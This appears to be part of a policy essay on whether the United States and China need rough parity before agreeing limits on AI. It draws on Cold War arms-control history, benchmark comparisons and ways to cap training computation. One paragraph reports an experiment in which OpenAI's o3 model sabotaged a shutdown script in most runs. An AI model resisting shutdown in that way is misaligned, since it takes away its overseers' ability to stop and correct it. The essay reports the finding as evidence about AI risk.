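The case for limits before the capability exists depends on the long delay before 1972 having had causes that governments can now avoid, such as Soviet suspicion in 1946 or the lack of any means of checking. If the delay occurred because rivals limit only what they have already built, MIRI's draft and Plan A would both require something without precedent between great powers. Both also depend on unequal rivals being able to agree, since the United States would give up a lead. Chips would have to work as well as launchers did as a thing to count, and keep doing so for about a decade under Plan A and possibly several decades under MIRI's draft. Both proposals, like the case for talks first, also require that rivals can start bargaining before they share an idea of what a stable competition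 would look like.

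## The case for waiting, and the case against signing limits at all

Some people who draw on the same Cold War record think the United States and China should not sign limits on AI now. One group expects worthwhile limits later, once the two countries are comparably strong and have equal reason to fear each other. Another opposes binding limits while the two remain political enemies, because it expects the United States to obey them and China to cheat. A further objection is that AI is too general a technology to limit the way states limited nuclear weapons.

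### Waiting for an equal

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review from the same month, asks what Washington should do with such an advantage while it lasts. It likens China to the Soviet Union and concludes that the two governments cannot talk credibly about controlling AI until Beijing's models are about as capable as America's.

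Simple bargaining logic suggests that limits are hard to agree on while one country is ahead. The country that is behind will suspect that any ceiling would keep it behind, and the country in front gains little from a rival's promise not to do what the rival cannot yet do.

The author still wants Washington to act in the meantime, under a policy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". The United States would reaffirm that it will not attack civilian infrastructure and that China must not either. Whenever a new model passed a defined threshold above the state of the art, a pause would give defenders time to catch up, and Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its own models overtook America's. The two governments would also declare a common interest in keeping the most dangerous systems away from non-state actors. Deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes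 in China's conduct in cyberspace. Anthropic had recently accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for espionage.

But a mutual promise to pause is itself a limit, and the author proposes that the United States offer one to a weaker rival. The claim about parity therefore seems to apply to comprehensive controls, not to every commitment.

The length of the wait is also unclear. Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months. But the China Books Review essay predicts that Washington will tighten its chip controls to delay parity, which would also delay the talks that depend on it. To soften the effect, the essay suggests letting Anthropic's engineers test selected Chinese firms' software for flaws. It also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it will have to sabotage American AI.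 Waiting for parity while working to prevent it could be the most dangerous combination.

According to Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, some American policymakers want instead to extend the American lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will prefer a deal soon to a more lopsided one later. This could work on Mahmood's reading of history, in which every bilateral strategic agreement came either between countries at overall parity or after one of them decided that it could not win and had better accept an inferior position.

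Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would settle for permanent second place. They too would have Washington threaten to throttle China, but to get a deal that binds both countries. If they are right, a longer lead helps only if Washington is prepared to give some of it up.

### Equally exposed

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, emphasise danger more than strength. Their report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to control the bomb, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Hatz's account of the report, the treaty did better because by 1968 the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and found that they both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement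 on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and see a benefit in collective restraint.

In 1968 the United States had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet each could already devastate the other, so they were equally exposed without being equally strong. The treaty is therefore poor evidence for waiting until China's models match America's, and better evidence for waiting until both governments are frightened.

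Even then, the treaty has limited bearing on a cap that would restrain the two leading powers, because it let Washington and Moscow keep their arsenals and mainly required other states to forgo such weapons. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists or additional states, and *Before parity* recommends an immediate declaration on part of that.

Exposure is harder to define for AI. A country can be exposed to its rival's AI systems, as it can to its rival's missiles, but also to its own, which is the danger Kokotajlo stresses. If that danger is real, the leading country might be the most exposed, even before its rival catches up.

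The condition that Boudreaux and colleagues set also depends partly on what governments believe. Talks cannot give two governments equal numbers of chips, but they can let them compare evidence about which systems are dangerous and why. People who want talks now could therefore accept the whole RAND argument and cite it as a reason to begin.

### Gray's paradox

The best-known argument that arms control between enemies cannot work comes from the British-American strategist Colin Gray, in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). The core of it is a short chain of reasoning:

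1. States arm against each other because they have political quarrels that they might fight over.
2. The more likely two states are to fight, the more each values the weapons that would help it win, and the less willing it is to give them up.
3. Bitter enemies will therefore accept only limits that cost them little, or limits that they expect to evade.
4. Once the quarrel fades, the same states may accept limits that really bind, but by then they are unlikely to fight anyway.

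Sibylle Bauer, who writes on conventional arms control, summarizes Gray's conclusion: arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when it is possible. According to LibraryCat's description of his book, Gray concluded that arms control had never worked because it never could.

The obvious objection to Gray's argument is that the superpowers signed a series of treaties while they were still enemies. His supporters can answer that those treaties changed little, and there is considerable evidence for this. SALT I froze the number of launchers, but the number of Soviet warheads went on to triple. The treaties that reduced forces were signed in 1987 and 1991, when the Cold War was ending, as Gray's reasoning would predict.

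The ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way. Each side gave up a nationwide missile defence in 1972, and neither had built one when the United States withdrew thirty years later. Possible explanations are that the defences of the time worked badly, so neither side lost much, or that hostility had already eased. The second explanation needs a measure of hostility other than the treaty itself, because otherwise any signed treaty would count as proof that the signatories were no longer real enemies. In May 1972 the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming, and later that month President Nixon signed the treaty in Moscow.

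The second step is probably the weakest. It assumes that governments want weapons mainly to win a war, and so leaves out the military interests that Schelling and Halperin thought even bitter enemies share. Gray's paradox holds only if those interests are too small to support a treaty that matters.

Gray's followers think Americans see shared interests that aren't there. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls it "culturally egotistical" to assume that an opponent has the same objectives as the United States. That is a fair warning to negotiators, but two governments can sign the same text for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) criticises writers who insist on a single logic by which arms control prevents war. Moscow might have signed a limit to save money or to hold back American technology, while Washington signed it for stability. It is harder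 for Gray's critics to show that an agreement with such mixed motives lasts once one side's reasons change.

### Denying China the inputs

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, apply this reasoning to AI. Dodge has also written a history of arms control. Her institute's review compared the book to Gray's work and said it showed a century of agreements that left the United States worse off (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

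Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the Chinese Communist Party and the United States want different world orders, and that no invention will change that. They give two reasons why Beijing nevertheless supports international rules for AI. First, American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, whereas the party could make sure Chinese companies did not. They believe China has treated trade agreements this way, and they liken this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's conduct under nuclear treaties. Second, China is behind in foundation models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else.

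They add that a country that cheats on a treaty gains both the forbidden weapons and knowledge of how they behave, while a country that complies stops learning about the technology it is trying to control.

Verification could in principle remove much of the advantage of cheating, but Dodge and Hochberg think it is impossible for AI. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and then help to design a protein in the evening, with no change that an inspector could see. States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and the article denies that inspections or ceilings can work for any of them. (This passage comes from a section that Dodge and Hochberg say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, with their editing.)

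Dodge and Hochberg also distrust milder arrangements. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States and others shared civilian nuclear technology under international auspices, and some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. They fear that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, would spread AI in the same way while Beijing shaped its rules.

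They propose instead that the United States deny China and its allies the inputs to advanced AI. The controls would cover chips, including those already sold, the machines that make them, remote access through cloud services, designs, software and the movement of skilled people. They cite estimates of five to ten years for the half-life of Western control over these inputs, and think strict enforcement could achieve ten. Meanwhile, they want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

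Supporters of denying China chips admit that enforcement is poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. These examples somewhat weaken the argument about verification, because a government that wants to deny China chips has to know where chips go and who uses them, which is much of what a treaty inspector would want to know. Denial does have one advantage over a treaty. If a tenth of the chips leak, China still has fewer than it would otherwise, whereas under a treaty the same leak might let it overtake an American industry that had stopped.

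The larger difficulty is the danger from AI itself. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had. They say that such systems are developing a mind of their own and that finding a way to control their spread is extremely important. Yet their policy addresses only the spread to adversaries. China's inability to build a model would not help if an American laboratory lost control of its own. Their advice to go as fast as possible makes much less sense if the main danger is losing control of AI rather than Chinese power.

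### Talk, but sign nothing

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank published a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, is friendlier to diplomacy. It welcomes talks, warns only against letting them drift into binding limits, and supports that warning with two historical examples.

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships by tonnage, and for about a decade they designed their fleets around the limits. When Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, the others had navies organised around restrictions that their likely enemy no longer observed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way. The Soviet Union signed it and stayed in while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and the parties that complied could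 not respond because they did not know about it.

R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and on how little a country loses by defecting. The naval case does not fit that explanation well. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. While the treaty lasted, it also held Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships, so the leading powers got something for their restraint. Their failure was to make poor use of Japan's notice. The biological convention is a much better example of undetected cheating, but it had no inspection system. Together the two cases support a narrower rule, that a country should sign only limits it can check and should prepare for the other side to leave.

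R Street would reply that nothing about AI can be checked well enough. It says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the internal values set during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. That is a sound objection to counting parameters, but most serious treaty proposals would count chips or computation instead, and R Street would need a separate argument against those.

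R Street does recommend measures modelled on the hotline: continuous contact, voluntary norms, channels for managing a crisis, and some common understanding about AI in military systems. It wants engineers to take part in the talks and is uneasy that the Treasury Department leads the American side, because finance officials may be tempted to produce commitments and metrics for a summit.

Events since then have roughly followed this advice. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) points out that neither arrangement counts as arms control, because neither restrains innovation or includes any means of verification or enforcement. Supporters of small first steps can see these arrangements as a start, while R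 Street would favor stopping there.

### A technology that is not a weapon

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argue that AI is the wrong kind of technology for nuclear-style control, whoever the parties are. Their case does not depend on China acting in bad faith.

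The first difference between AI and nuclear technology is how widely people use them. The most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses will probably be in support work rather than in weapons. A government that limited missile launchers gave up only military benefits, but one that limited general AI models might also give up civilian benefits, such as better hospitals and cheaper bank loans.

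Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the few states that can supply them can exclude others. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent input for AI. Advanced chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers already get chips into China, Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Anyone who has a trained model's file can also copy it. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay a technology's spread but cannot prevent it. Dodge and Hochberg also call AI a general-purpose technology, but they are confident enough in the same chokepoints to base a whole strategy on them.

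Finally, a state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The value of AI, like that of aircraft or electricity, rises by degrees, so there is no single threshold that an agreement could keep states from crossing.

This last point is strong against an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that have the weapon and those that do not, but weaker against one modelled on SALT I. By 1972 both superpowers had had the bomb for more than twenty years, and they were bargaining over how many launchers and how much missile defence each could have. Negotiators can set a ceiling on something whose value rises gradually, but they cannot easily agree where to set it, since there is no natural place for it.

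Horowitz and Kahn also allow that AI would resemble the bomb if a breakthrough to superintelligence gave its creator a lasting advantage, though in June 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's Plan A are written for that case, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a system is coming and how soon. Someone who expects it within a few years can accept everything Horowitz and Kahn say about ordinary AI and still want a treaty.

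For ordinary AI, they prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies. Their objection does not rule out every agreement between nuclear powers. Horowitz directed Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, when the article appeared. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the institute announced a search for narrow measures on AI in nuclear forces that Beijing and Washington might both accept. It doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system with three nuclear peers instead of two, but it thinks there may be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone.

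### What has to be true of the Cold War

The case for waiting rests on the claim that inequality kept rivals from limiting their main weapons. Its supporters also need to decide whether equal strength or mutual vulnerability made limits possible, since the United States and China could reach one without the other. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that a shared understanding of stability has to come first, the United States and the Soviet Union should have had one before they signed limits in 1972.

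Gray's argument depends on the claim that the treaties signed in the hostile years restrained nothing either side badly wanted. Dodge and Hochberg's argument requires that Soviet cheating brought real military gains and that American inspectors could not have caught it in time. They also assume that the trailing side will be keen to negotiate, whereas *Before parity* assumes that it will not negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union's behaviour while it trailed, from 1946 until the late 1960s, should count against at least one of these two assumptions.

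R Street's position holds only if the hotline was useful by itself and talks can continue for years without creating pressure for a treaty. Horowitz and Kahn's argument depends least on the history of US–Soviet bargaining. It would be weakest if the 1972 launcher limits turned out to have worked even though launchers were only a rough proxy for what each side feared, because a limit on chips would also have to rely on a rough proxy.

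## Whether a deal needs rough parity

Two rivals have rough parity when neither has an advantage it could use to decide the contest, even if their forces differ in make-up. People who want to wait for parity before limiting AI could mean equal numbers, equal vulnerability or equal political standing. Equal numbers, such as the same count of missiles or chips, are the easiest to check. Rivals can be equally vulnerable without equal numbers, because a small force that survives a first strike can still devastate the attacker. They have equal political standing when each government accepts that the other has the same right to security, and neither signs as the junior partner.

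The Soviet Union gained all three between about 1965 and 1972, so dates alone cannot show which of them made the 1972 agreements possible. What each government refused and accepted in those years is better evidence.

### The freeze that Moscow refused

In January 1964, President Johnson asked the Soviet Union to "explore freezing the numbers and kinds" of both sides' strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning offensive and defensive missiles and planes. American diplomats proposed a verified freeze to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Moscow did not accept it because the United States had more weapons at the time, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

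The table shows how the two missile forces changed over the following years. The 1972 row gives the levels at which SALT I froze them, including Soviet launchers still under construction. Those levels come from a set of school revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) (AQA A-Level History)*. The earlier Soviet figures are rounded because published estimates differ a little.

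| Year | US land-based | Soviet land-based | US submarine-based | Soviet submarine-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | about 180 | about 40 | about 140 | fewer than 100, all short-range |
| 1969 | 1,054 | about 1,050 | 656 | about 200 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 656 | 740 |

By the end of 1964 the United States led by at least four to one in land-based intercontinental missiles, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. The Soviet Union had rejected the American plan of 1946 partly because it, too, would have locked in an American lead. The month Johnson proposed the freeze, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described a force that could "ensure the destruction, singly or in combination" of the Soviet Union and Communist China, as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

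Soviet diplomats were willing to negotiate while their country was behind. From 1962 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed that both countries destroy nearly all their missiles early on and each keep a small agreed number until disarmament was complete. The United States would have given up far more than the Soviet Union, and it did not take up the proposal. The weaker power wanted low, equal ceilings and disliked a freeze, while the stronger power wanted the reverse. Dodge and Hochberg expect a trailing China to be keen on a treaty, while *Before parity* predicts that it will hold back. The Soviet record supports the first prediction for a treaty that sets low, equal ceilings and the second for a freeze.

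In a 1965 policy review, Washington took up the freeze again, this time with reductions, according to a government history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Johnson then pressed the Kremlin for a strategic arms agreement during his last two years as president, as the State Department's Office of the Historian recounts. Moscow agreed to talks in mid-1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them. When the talks opened in November 1969, the two countries had almost the same number of land-based missiles, and President Nixon had already said that "sufficiency" was a better goal than superiority.

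This is the best Cold War evidence that parity matters. The United States wanted a limit throughout, so it was Moscow that changed its mind, and the size of the Soviet missile force had changed more than almost anything else. But other changes may also explain the shift. The 1964 offer came with inspection, which Soviet leaders had long regarded as spying, and by 1969 satellites could do much of that work. The Office of the Historian also describes how Khrushchev's fall in 1964 and the war in Vietnam soured relations for several years. And Moscow agreed in 1968, while it still had fewer land-based missiles than the United States and far fewer on submarines. It may only have needed confidence that it would soon catch up.

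### Limits between unequal powers

The Soviet Union had already signed one limit, the 1963 test ban, while clearly behind the United States. The treaty restricted testing but let both arsenals grow, so Moscow could sign it and still catch up.

The Interim Agreement of 1972, the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles, is a harder case for anyone who thinks parity means equal numbers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both sides promised not to build new silos for land-based missiles or significantly enlarge existing ones. They could add submarine launchers only by giving up older launchers, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 submarine launchers and the United States up to 710. Because each new launcher replaced an older one, total launchers stayed at 2,358 for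 the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States.

Nixon accepted a ceiling about a quarter lower than the Soviet one because the United States was ahead in weapons that the agreement did not limit. It had 450 strategic bombers to the Soviet Union's 140. It had also begun to fit its missiles with MIRVs, groups of warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, puts the American lead in MIRVs at five years. It attributes that lead to the delay after Czechoslovakia, because the United States tested MIRVs successfully during the extra year and negotiators then left them unrestricted. Moscow justified its larger share by pointing to other weapons the agreement left out, namely American aircraft based in Europe and British and French missile submarines, all of which could reach Soviet territory.

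The United States also gave up very little by accepting the freeze. It had stopped adding launchers in 1967, while the Soviet land-based force, counting silos under construction, had grown by more than 500 launchers since 1969. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up, but by 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers and the freeze limited its lead.

The negotiators agreed to equal limits where these were easy to arrange. The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, allowed each side 200 interceptors, a limit later reduced to 100. Three days after the treaty, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a declaration of principles that based relations on equality and rejected attempts to gain one-sided advantages. The declaration limited no weapons, but Soviet leaders prized it as American recognition that the Soviet Union was a power of equal rank.

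Fifty years earlier, Japan had agreed to an openly unequal limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would accept 60%. In exchange, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, so Japan could still expect to dominate its own waters with a smaller fleet.

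Japan therefore had security without equal numbers or equal standing, and its unequal standing eventually helped end the treaty. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start. In 1934 Tokyo demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies, and when the others refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

These cases suggest that countries don't need equal numbers to sign a deal. In 1922 and 1972, governments accepted unequal ceilings when they felt safe enough under them. Standing seems to affect how long the weaker party stays in a deal more than whether it signs. But this reading rests on very few treaties. In 1972 the two powers were also close enough overall that both could describe the result as parity, so these cases offer little evidence about a country that is far behind in everything.

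### The Jackson Amendment

The US Senate revived the demand for equal numbers. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, thought the Interim Agreement would become dangerous once the Soviet Union also had MIRVs, because the Soviets had more missiles and many of them were larger. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 to add Jackson's amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment, which the White House supported, asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

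This was legally a request but politically close to a condition, because a full treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers a side, which became the basis of SALT II. They reached a common number partly by changing what they counted. The total now included bombers, where the United States was ahead, and Moscow dropped its demand to include American aircraft in Europe.

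Jackson's military argument was reasonable, since the Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs within a few years. But the amendment also appealed to people who had never thought about how many warheads a missile could carry. They could easily see that the American limit of 1,710 launchers was lower than the Soviet limit of 2,358, but it took several minutes to explain why the difference might not matter. A president who brought home an AI agreement with a lower American ceiling on anything visible would face the same difficulty, even if American engineers thought it a good bargain. China's leaders do not need votes from an opposition, but they present themselves as having ended the country's humiliation by stronger powers, so a visibly lower Chinese ceiling would be awkward for them too.

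### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure for models whose weights anyone can download. It takes the best such model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so China leads in open-weight models by about three months.

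Official and semi-official estimates vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, and judged it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, and Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who considers Chinese models broadly comparable to the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) credited Chinese open-weight models with "near-frontier performance", but found that much of their apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

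These sources have different motives. The House committee wants the United States to build its own open-weight alternative, and a narrow gap helps its case, while China Daily sees a narrow gap as an achievement. But most of the disagreement comes from how they measure the gap.

Some of it is only timing. On 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's gap was 64 days. It rose to 93 by early December because no better open-weight model came out in those 29 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every release cycle, so a figure taken in the week of a Chinese release will make China's lag look smaller than it usually is. An average avoids this. Epoch's average since January 2026 is four months, but it also compares open models with closed ones, so it leaves out the models that Chinese companies keep closed.

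The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on those with published questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train a model on published questions, on purpose or by accident. CAISI likewise found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker in private testing than DeepSeek's report suggested.

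Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how much a model's standing can depend on the test. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It also beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published their results on cyberattack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). One of the tests required a model to build a complete working attack from a known software flaw, as NIST's *UK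 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. A negotiator worried about cyberattacks would have learned almost nothing from the website results. The cyber figures are now dated, because Moonshot has since released a better model.

Old tests also stop being useful. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* recalls that in mid-2023 simple multiple-choice questions could represent frontier models' abilities. A benchmark that every good model passes will show parity between them even if their abilities differ.

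Percentages cause a separate confusion, because a gap of a few points can conceal a real difference in useful work. China Daily also reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", also based on benchmark percentages, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Mozilla instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models have been doubling that length about every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long.

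All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the real gap is wider than any public measure shows.

### Compute, chips and use

The gap in compute is far larger. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, writes in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) says that the two countries together house 90% of frontier computing power. Both estimates can be right, because companies can own data centres abroad and frontier computing power is only part of the total.

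US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" on chips. The most advanced chip that Chinese firms can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models for several reasons. Training a single model takes a small part of a large country's compute, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and, if the House committee is right, learn from the output of American models. The lag in models is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under a limit on compute, the resource in which the two countries are least equal.

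China leads in usage by some measures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens (chunks of text). OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies, but its figures exclude customers who buy directly from American companies, so they probably overstate China's share. Still, the House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

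Kahl expects this pattern to continue and calls it an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. The United States would stay ahead in the most advanced models and services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper, slightly weaker models around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers competing on things other than having the most advanced models, both because the industry is constrained and because Beijing wants them to. If Kahl is right, the two countries may never reach numerical parity, but they might still reach the kind of balance that existed in 1972, when each side led in something and neither lead was decisive. That balance would fail if one lead turned out to be worth much more than the others, as many people in American AI companies expect of the lead in the most advanced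 models.

### Why a weaker party hesitates

Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. Part of the reason is the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. After losing the First Opium War in 1842, China ceded Hong Kong to Britain and opened ports on British terms, and other powers later extracted similar concessions. Zhao says this history has made officials wary of any deal that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

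China's record on nuclear weapons partly supports this. It has refused to join American and Russian talks on reducing nuclear forces, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. In 2020 its chief arms control official took a position close to Gromyko's in 1962, saying that China would happily join as soon as the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

Yet in 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than a thousand. The treaty held every country to the same rule, and China had just finished a final series of tests that it wanted. China has never ratified the treaty, but it has kept to the ban. Chinese governments can evidently accept an agreement that leaves them behind, at least if the text treats them as equals and they already have what they consider the minimum they need. The Economist reports that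 Chinese diplomats have floated pausing AI development. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, dismisses such statements as a performance meant to embarrass the Americans. But China could also be sincere, since it would gain from a general slowdown, as Dodge and Hochberg point out.

Friedman turns this into a general objection to Plan A. Washington will reject a deal that gives China time and access to catch up, and Beijing will see a deal that preserves a decisive American advantage as containment enforced by treaty. Verification can't help if every division of the gains is unacceptable to one side or the other. This is a serious problem, but it depends on both governments caring mainly about their relative position. The more each government fears its own AI systems, the more unequal a deal it could tolerate.

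### Three ways to cap computation

The form of a limit matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose a leader's largest training run uses 8 units of computation and a follower's uses 2, and both would double every year without a deal. Negotiators could set the same cap for both, set caps proportional to their current runs, or freeze both at today's levels.

| Agreement | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Largest runs after three years |
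|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 64 and 16 |
| Equal cap | 16 | 16 | After one year | After three years | 16 and 16 |
| Ratio cap (4 to 1) | 16 | 4 | After one year | After one year | 16 and 4 |
| Freeze | 8 | 2 | Immediately | Immediately | 8 and 2 |

The equal cap looks fairest on paper, but for two years it restrains only the leader, and by the end of the third year the leader's advantage in computation is gone. An American negotiator would struggle to defend it at home, though a Chinese one could. The ratio cap stops both countries on the same day and keeps the follower at a quarter of the leader's level, as the naval treaty kept Japan at three-fifths. The freeze does the same a year sooner and is essentially what Johnson offered in 1964.

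Growth rates can change which side a freeze disadvantages. If the leader had already stopped enlarging its training runs, as the United States had stopped adding missile launchers by 1972, a freeze would restrain only the follower.

Negotiators could also set an equal cap below the levels both countries have already reached, as MIRI's draft does. A limit of 1 unit would bind both countries immediately, but the leader would have to come down from 8 units and the follower only from 2.

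Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better methods and data would keep improving models under a cap. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and that both countries use the same ones. Without a deal, the follower then progresses sixfold a year (twice the computation and three times the efficiency), and with a fourfold disadvantage it reaches the leader's current level in about nine months. If a ratio cap or a freeze stops the growth in computation, only methods improve, and the follower needs about 15 months. The agreement would leave the ratio untouched but lengthen the follower's lag by two-thirds, which would give Chinese officials a concrete reason for the fear that Zhao describes.

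An equal cap is also risky, because the closer the rivals are, the less time either has to respond if the other breaks out of the agreement. Finke assumes a seven-month American lead and recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest build-out of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

The 1972 agreement suggests a way to combine these forms. Washington might accept an equal cap on training computation if an AI deal left uncapped an area where the United States leads, such as the total compute available to serve customers. Beijing could then point to the equal cap at home. Whether this would satisfy both sides depends on how much each values the uncapped lead. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, a lead in compute for running models could become the most valuable one.

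### What would show that parity is unnecessary

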